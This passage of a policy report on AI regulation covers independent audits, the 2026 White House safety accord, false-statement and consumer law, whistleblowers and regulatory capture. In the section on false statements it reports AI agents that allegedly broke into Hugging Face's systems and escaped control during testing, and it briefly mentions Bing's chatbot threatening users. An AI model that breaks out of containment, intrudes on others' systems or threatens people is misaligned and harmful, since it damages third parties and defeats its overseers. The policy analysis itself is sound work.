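Anthropic says independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the November assessment, although it used Anthropic's models for free. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture partners with Anthropic to help companies adopt Claude, so it could have more to lose than METR from an unwelcome finding.

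The new arrangement still lacks the random assignment and repeat checks used in the Gujarat experiment. Anthropic chose METR and can presumably end its access. METR's people also work alongside the staff whose claims they check, which helps them understand the evidence but may make them reluctant to criticise colleagues.

A government could reduce evaluators' dependence on developers even if only a few organisations were qualified to evaluate frontier models. When developers choose their own evaluators, one that writes a harsh report may lose every future contract. If an official instead drew lots among three evaluators, each would have a one-in-three chance of the next contract, whatever it had written in its last report. The state could charge developers for the work and pay the evaluators itself. It could also ask a second evaluator to repeat a fifth of the checks, without telling the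 first which ones.

Repeat checks would work best for facts, such as how many times staff ran a test or whether they left out a result. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra worries that people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science can support it. The companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor can verify, and there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An audit can establish that a developer reported its results accurately, but officials would still have to decide how much those results prove.

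### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord has four layers: internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). It is "morally binding", which means that the companies have made a public promise but no law requires them to keep it. Duball concludes that the US will continue to let major developers regulate themselves (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

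The original text had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for introducing technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic company rules for the safeguards, and try to convene independent board members to check that the company is following them |

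Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. A company can therefore keep its promise by signing a contract in December, even if the audit takes years.

Each company will also hire its own auditor, the arrangement that the Gujarat experimenters set out to change. AI auditors face more public attention than factory inspectors did, and a firm like Accenture has a wide reputation to protect, but Arthur Andersen's reputation did not prevent its audit failures at Enron. The accord would be more useful for a cost-benefit review if the auditors published their terms, including who could remove material from their reports. Illinois could learn from the first audits before its own legal requirement begins in 2028.

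### The law on false statements

Auditors may find a false statement, but someone also has to punish it. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are both reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could therefore break the law by saying its model was safe without good grounds, even if it sincerely believed the claim. This is useful because California does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. The exemption still protects a developer whose sincere and reasonable judgement turned out to be wrong.

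State and federal consumer laws also prohibit deception, and officials have used them more visibly. CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible consumer protection violations and had asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The investigation does not mean that either company did anything wrong.

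The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It has to obtain an order against the company and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order, twice the penalty needed in the example. But a developer not yet under an order has much less to fear.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than directly under SB 53.

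According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If this is correct, anyone who estimated the risk from public information would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents.

The gap does not by itself show that OpenAI misled anyone. SB 53 does not require developers to publish incidents, and most near misses fall outside its reporting duty. OpenAI may also have included minor events in its count for the investigators that it did not consider worth publishing. Knowing how serious the unpublished incidents were would help settle this, but the California Attorney General says that OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all of them. The state says it received mostly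 public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

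California is asking for up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, as well as any profits from the alleged violations. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, based on about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. Taking away the profits from violations may deter a company more, because it removes the gain, however large.

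Eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm to users, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violence. Iowa's attorney general also accused OpenAI of lying about ChatGPT's safety. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built age-specific protections that many competitors lack.

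Florida sued OpenAI in June and is seeking to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable (Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026)). Personal liability could deter an executive who would be willing to risk the company's money. It could also make executives reluctant to say more about risk than the law requires.

These consumer cases mainly concern what OpenAI told the public. An inflated cost estimate in a letter to an agency would more likely fall under the federal law against false statements to the government, which carries up to five years in prison. Courts can also fine a company up to twice what it gained from the crime. If that were the only punishment, even the maximum fine would deter a lie only when the chance of conviction exceeded 50%.

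Prosecutors would also have to prove that the company knew the statement was false. That is hard with a forecast, because a developer that spends less than it predicted may have found a cheaper method. But if its managers had already approved a much lower budget when they sent the letter, the forecast looks like a lie. An outsider is unlikely to find that budget without an insider's help.

### Employees who report their companies

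In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases revealed by someone outside top management, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Journalists and industry regulators exposed about 13% each. The study included only detected frauds, so it could not measure how many each group had missed.

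In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or substantially changed their job for speaking out. Dyck and colleagues found that money helps explain why some employees report anyway.

Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. This matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. One study found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in industries where these rewards were generally unavailable. The industries differ in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study found no evidence that the stronger rewards had led to more frivolous suits.

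Since 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission has had a whistleblower programme that pays 10% to 30% of the money collected when a tip leads to penalties above $1 million. An employee of an AI developer could qualify by exposing a lie to investors, but not by exposing a lie told only to a safety regulator. The False Claims Act would help only if the developer had cheated the government out of money, for example by making false safety claims about a model it sold to the government.

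SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation but does not reward them for reporting. It covers people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. To be protected, they must reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. A large developer must also let them report anonymously inside the company and send them monthly updates on its investigation.

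These protections leave out contractors, most engineers, and anyone who goes to a journalist. California's general whistleblower law covers some of these people, because it protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law to the government. An engineer outside the safety team who reported a false statement about catastrophic risk should therefore have some protection. The worst gap is for conduct that is misleading but legal. An accountant who knew that the company had presented its whole safety budget as the cost of a new rule might have no protected way to say so.

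Apart from the risk of retaliation, many AI employees have a financial reason to stay quiet because they own shares in their companies. In 2024 OpenAI faced criticism over exit agreements that threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested shares if they disparaged the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the terms. Even without such a threat, an employee who exposes a serious problem may reduce the value of their own shares.

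Rewards based on a share of penalties work badly when the penalties are small. Suppose an employee has $5 million in shares and future pay and a 40% chance of losing it by speaking out, for an expected loss of $2 million. If California paid 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, the reward would be only $300,000. If a regulator could impose the $600 million fine from the earlier table and paid 10%, the reward would be $60 million. That could be worth pursuing even with a small chance of success, though it could also attract weak accusations that officials would have to investigate.

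Employees can greatly reduce the penalty needed to deter misreporting, even if each is unlikely to speak up. Suppose 20 people know about the false report worth $500 million, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Combined with the 20% chance that officials find out by themselves, this raises the chance of detection from 20% to 71%. The penalty needed falls from $2.5 billion to about $700 million.

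A developer can respond by telling fewer people. If only five employees know, the chance of detection is 38% and the penalty has to be about $1.3 billion. The real chance may be lower because colleagues influence one another. Large companies have usually found it difficult to limit a secret to five people because they need many more to run tests and write reports. As developers hand more of that work to AI agents, fewer employees will know enough to contradict the published version.

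## How reviewers come to depend on firms' figures, and how to reduce it

A slanted report can influence a rule even when honest officials suspect something is wrong with it, because they may have no other figures or no time to check the ones they have.

### Capture by reward and capture by information

Regulatory capture happens when companies influence a regulator to put their interests ahead of the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which treats regulation as a trade. An industry wants favours from the government, such as limits on new competitors, and offers votes and money in return. Regulators may also profit personally, for example if a company later offers them a well-paid job.

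*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how companies can capture a regulator without rewarding its officials. A US agency has to consider every comment it receives on a proposed rule. Courts limit the length of briefs, but agencies accept comments of any length, and a company may sue if it thinks officials ignored its argument. Companies with a lot at stake therefore have good reason to submit everything they can. As the technical detail piles up, groups with less money can no longer afford to read it and drop out. Officials then have nobody to tell them which of the companies' claims are wrong or trivial, and some of those claims influence the final rule. Wagner calls this information capture, and argues that it can happen even if officials try to resist it and the companies don't mean to overwhelm anyone.

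The economists Per Agrell and Axel Gautier offer a simpler reason in their theory of "soft capture". A regulator may accept a firm's data, despite knowing the data could be biased, because collecting its own is expensive.

Suppose an agency can use a company's cost estimate for free or spend $500,000 on an accurate one. The company's estimate has a one in ten chance of leading to a wrong decision that would cost the public $20 million. The accurate estimate would therefore save the public $2 million on average, four times its price. But the agency would pay the $500,000 from its own budget and receive none of the $2 million, so the official in charge may well use the company's figure. Stricter limits on gifts and job offers would not help, because the company gives the official nothing but the estimate.

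AI regulators may be especially likely to depend on companies in this way. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the risk of capture is greatest where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

### How one-sided the information is

Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, summarises their results. Before proposing a rule, the EPA had an average of 178 contacts with outsiders about it. Contacts with industry outnumbered those with public interest groups by 170 to one, which implies that these groups had about one contact per rule. Industry also sent 81% of the comments on the proposals, and public interest groups sent 4%. Of the changes the EPA made between the proposal and the final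 rule, 83% weakened the rule.

These figures fit the theory of information capture but do not prove it. Some of the companies' objections were probably correct, and an agency that expects to bargain may start with a stricter proposal than it wants.

The White House office that checks agencies' cost-benefit reviews also hears mostly from industry. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that 65% of participants in the office's meetings represented regulated industries and 12% represented public interest groups. Rules that came up in these meetings were 29% more likely to change. The center campaigns for stronger regulation, and controversial rules probably attract both more meetings and more changes. However, a book on preventing regulatory capture from the Tobin Project, a US research organisation, concludes that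 people have often greatly exaggerated past capture, and counts public comments and the office's cost-benefit reviews among the defences against it.

Public comments on AI seem less one-sided than those on air pollution. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses sent 709 of them, or 27%, though the researchers counted trade associations separately. For comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Of the citations commenters made to their own work, 55% came from 38 organisations, only ten of which were businesses. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that industry captures AI regulators through public comments alone.

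But citations are a poor measure of the information that matters most in a cost-benefit review. A developer that writes "this rule would cost us $40 million a year" gives officials a figure that nobody else can supply, without citing anything. The researchers also left out reports that commenters attached to their letters, had no record of private meetings, and could not tell what effect the comments had on officials.

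### What AI policy experts reported

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) looked beyond public comments. They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy, and asked which mattered most for general-purpose AI.

| Method of influence | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
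| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and events | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding facts or choosing favourable examples | 9 |
| Information overload | 1 |

The experts were therefore much more worried about companies withholding information than about companies sending too much. This may be partly because the US had few AI rules to comment on in early 2024.

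A former congressional staffer described a hearing where witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange mixed helpful expertise with points that suited the company. Officials can't easily dismiss testimony like this, because they need the expertise and may not be able to tell it apart from the rest.

Wei and colleagues collected opinions, so their study cannot show how often companies used each method or whether the methods worked. They did not choose the experts at random and approached nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Showing the experts a list may also have influenced their answers. Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured US AI policy. They mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three interviews covered Stigler's concern that companies would use regulation against competitors.

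*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used news articles instead of interviews and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles can reveal attempts at influence that experts forget to mention, but journalists are less likely to report something as dull as an agency accepting a spreadsheet without checking it.

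### Why officials still need developers

Officials who refused to listen to developers would avoid this influence but write worse rules. Coglianese and colleagues point out that companies know best how long a change to a product will take and what side effects it may have. For example, a regulator that wants to require airbags needs to know both how well they prevent deaths and that they can injure children and small adults. Similarly, an AI developer may know that a filter against dangerous biology questions also blocks questions from vaccine researchers.

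Groups other than developers also have an interest in the rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, schools, health care companies and the media, and that any of them could try to influence a regulator. Officials who excluded developers would hear more from people who expect to lose from AI, whose information could be slanted the other way.

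### Why a standard discount fails

Officials who expect exaggeration might cut every figure from industry by half. Suppose a rule would prevent 60 units of harm, and officials will reject it if they think it costs more than 60. The table shows what happens as the discount grows.

| Discount | Claim a firm needs to make to block the rule | Cost officials assume when a firm truthfully reports 90 |
|---|---|---|
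| None | More than 60 | 90 |
| 50% | More than 120 | 45 |
| 75% | More than 240 | 22.5 |

A firm willing to exaggerate can offset the discount by reporting a larger number. The firm that truthfully reports 90 gets a rule that costs 30 more than it is worth, so next time it will probably exaggerate too. Officials may respond with a bigger discount, but that penalizes truthful firms even more.

Discounting firms' figures by a standard amount works better if large claims are harder to support, because that limits how much firms can exaggerate. But an honest firm would still have to exaggerate to be treated fairly. Simpson also found that past forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so a standard discount would make some forecasts less accurate.

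### Independent estimates

A better approach is to estimate the cost without asking the firms. For example, METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took about 1,100 hours, the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks. At $100 an hour, the labour would cost $110,000. If a developer claimed that a similar assessment would cost it $20 million, officials could reasonably ask for a breakdown.

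The developer might have a good answer, because the $110,000 leaves out the time its own staff would spend on interviews and collecting data, and any delay to its products. These costs are the hardest for outsiders to estimate. Companies that sell testing services can quote prices, but they may quote low because they would benefit from a rule requiring testing.

Officials can save effort by first working out what cost would change their decision. If a rule prevents $60 million of harm and developers claim that it would cost $45 million, the benefit exceeds the cost even on their figures, so officials don't need to establish the true cost. This doesn't help if the estimate of harm also comes from developers, which is one reason to pay for outside auditors.

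### Sources with opposing interests

Officials can also look for a firm that gains by contradicting the others. Coglianese and colleagues recommend that regulators find, exploit and if necessary create differences between firms' interests.

Suppose a rule would cost developer A 10 and developer B 40, and A would gain 15 from customers who leave B. If neither developer reveals how cheaply it could comply, officials will reject the rule. If A reveals this and the rule is adopted, A gains 5 overall. But if B can retaliate in a way that costs A 8, A would lose 3 overall, so it will keep quiet. Officials could persuade A to disclose its costs by keeping its name secret, or by offering it something worth more than 3, such as extra time to comply.

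Coglianese and colleagues argue that a little favouritism of this kind can serve the public if the regulator learns enough in return. Forcing companies to disclose information is often less useful, because an agency may lack the legal power to demand it, and a company that answers under pressure will usually give only what the agency asked for.

This approach's weakness is that it works best informally, out of other firms' sight. B cannot correct a false claim it never sees, and A has a motive to understate the cost of a rule that hurts B. Secret conversations also make traditional regulatory capture easier. Officials could reduce these problems by publishing A's claim without naming A, though B may guess the source when there are only a few developers.

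On some questions all developers have the same interest, so none will contradict the others. Wagner suggests appointing an advocate for groups that cannot afford to take part. Wagner also suggests that courts defer more readily to an agency when all sides actively took part in making the rule. An advocate could read the technical comments and challenge weak arguments, but would have no more access to a developer's accounts than the agency does.

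### Statements to investors

Officials can check a developer's cost claims, as well as its risk claims, against what it tells investors. Suppose a developer with a yearly profit of $4 billion tells an agency that a proposed rule would cost it $1 billion a year. A quarter of its profit is clearly material, so once the rule is likely to pass, the developer should disclose a cost of that size in its securities filings. If it tells investors that it expects no material effect, officials should ask why.

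This check works only for large claims. A cost of $50 million would be 1.25% of the developer's profit, so the filings might not mention it even if the figure were correct. Private companies don't file such reports. Lawyers also tend to load filings with general warnings, for example that new regulation "could significantly increase our costs", which are compatible with almost any figure. If developers knew that officials made these comparisons, they would probably write more of these warnings.

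### Planning the later review

Before a rule takes effect, officials can decide what data they will use to judge it later. A wrong baseline was the most common error in the EPA forecasts that economists have reviewed, and the baseline is easiest to measure before the rule changes what firms do.

Reviewers could ask each developer what it spent on safety testing in the year before a rule takes effect, and use the same spending categories in later years. Suppose a developer spent $30 million before the rule, forecast $90 million under it and actually spent $50 million. If it would have kept spending $30 million without the rule, its forecast implied a compliance cost of $60 million, but the actual cost was $20 million. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so 2026 is the natural baseline year for both.

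A fast-growing developer would have spent more on testing even without the rule, and it could relabel ordinary work as compliance. Economists normally account for growth by comparing firms under the rule with similar firms elsewhere. But the largest developers sell their models worldwide and may run a single safety programme for all the laws they face, so there may be no unaffected firms to compare them with.

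Choosing the data in advance would also limit what officials can do to make their own rule look good, much as registering a drug trial limits its sponsor. It would not show that a forecast was wrong if that forecast had stopped a rule from being adopted.

### Rules that expire or tighten by default

Legislators can also change who loses when evidence is missing. If a rule expires after five years unless legislators renew it, its supporters have to show that it works, and firms that dislike it gain by keeping officials uncertain until the deadline. If a rule instead becomes stricter unless firms show that this would cost too much, firms have a reason to produce evidence.

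In the earlier example, a rule would prevent 40 of harm and cost a firm anything from zero to 100, and uninformed officials would reject it because the average cost is 50. The rule could instead take effect automatically unless a firm proves that its cost is above 40.

| Approach | Can firms prove their costs? | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Officials decide without information | No | 0 |
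| Rule takes effect by default | Yes | 0.4 × (40 − 20) = 8 |
| Rule takes effect by default | No | 40 − 50 = −10 |

The default works well if firms can prove their costs, because the 60% with costs above 40 will prove them and avoid the rule. If firms cannot, the default imposes a rule that does more harm than good. It therefore suits costs that firms already pay, such as yearly audit fees, better than forecasts about a new technology.

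A fixed date also gives firms time to prepare slanted figures. Legislators can change a default, as EU lawmakers did when they postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

### The burden of proof

These choices reflect a dispute over how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that a risk should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt rules that require a heavy commitment. They proposed that researchers first classify the risks and study how much danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology. Many of the same researchers later argued in *Science* that policy should also help generate evidence.

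In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies do much of the research and choose what to publish. For example, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also learn more about harms that are easy to measure or have already happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. A shuttle with a 10% chance of disaster on each flight would survive nine flights 39% of the time, so nine successes are weak evidence of safety.

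Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that the article did not list. A note was later added to the article that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong, and the other 12 authors signed it too.

A simple example shows why the source of the evidence matters. Suppose a strict rule would bring a net benefit of 40 if a danger is real and a net loss of 30 if it isn't, and each is equally likely. Ignoring any harm in the meantime, the options are worth:

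| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now | 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 30 = 5 |
| Wait for reliable evidence, then decide | 0.5 × 40 = 20 |
| Wait, but developers publish only reassuring results | 0 |
| Require disclosure at a cost of 3, then decide | 20 − 3 = 17 |

Waiting to regulate is the best choice if reliable evidence will emerge without officials having to act. But if developers hold back worrying results, officials who insist on proof will never adopt a proposed rule, even when the danger is real.

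Casper and colleagues therefore separate substantive rules, which limit what companies may do, from process rules, which require companies to document and report their activities. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* lists 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration of powerful models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

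Critics might object that these duties are a burden and will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information just because voters might act on it. They are less convincing when they call the downside of requiring developers to register their models practically negligible. That may be true of registration, but Polinsky and Shavell showed that a duty to publish test results can discourage a developer from testing.

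Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, makes a similar case for process rules but acknowledges that the usual comparison with tobacco companies is limited because some AI leaders publicly stress the risks of their products. She adds that a cynic could see this as a way to persuade regulators that only the developers can solve the problem, which would make officials depend on them even more.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that policy needs evidence and that the current evidence is poor. Bommasani's group also called for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry, although Casper and colleagues complain that the group gave regulators no particular role in these measures. The two sides disagree mostly about what to do until the evidence improves, and about whether developers or regulators should have to prove their case.

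In 2024 California's Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and said the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that consists largely of process rules. But legislators had removed its requirement for independent audits, so most of the evidence it produces will still come from developers.
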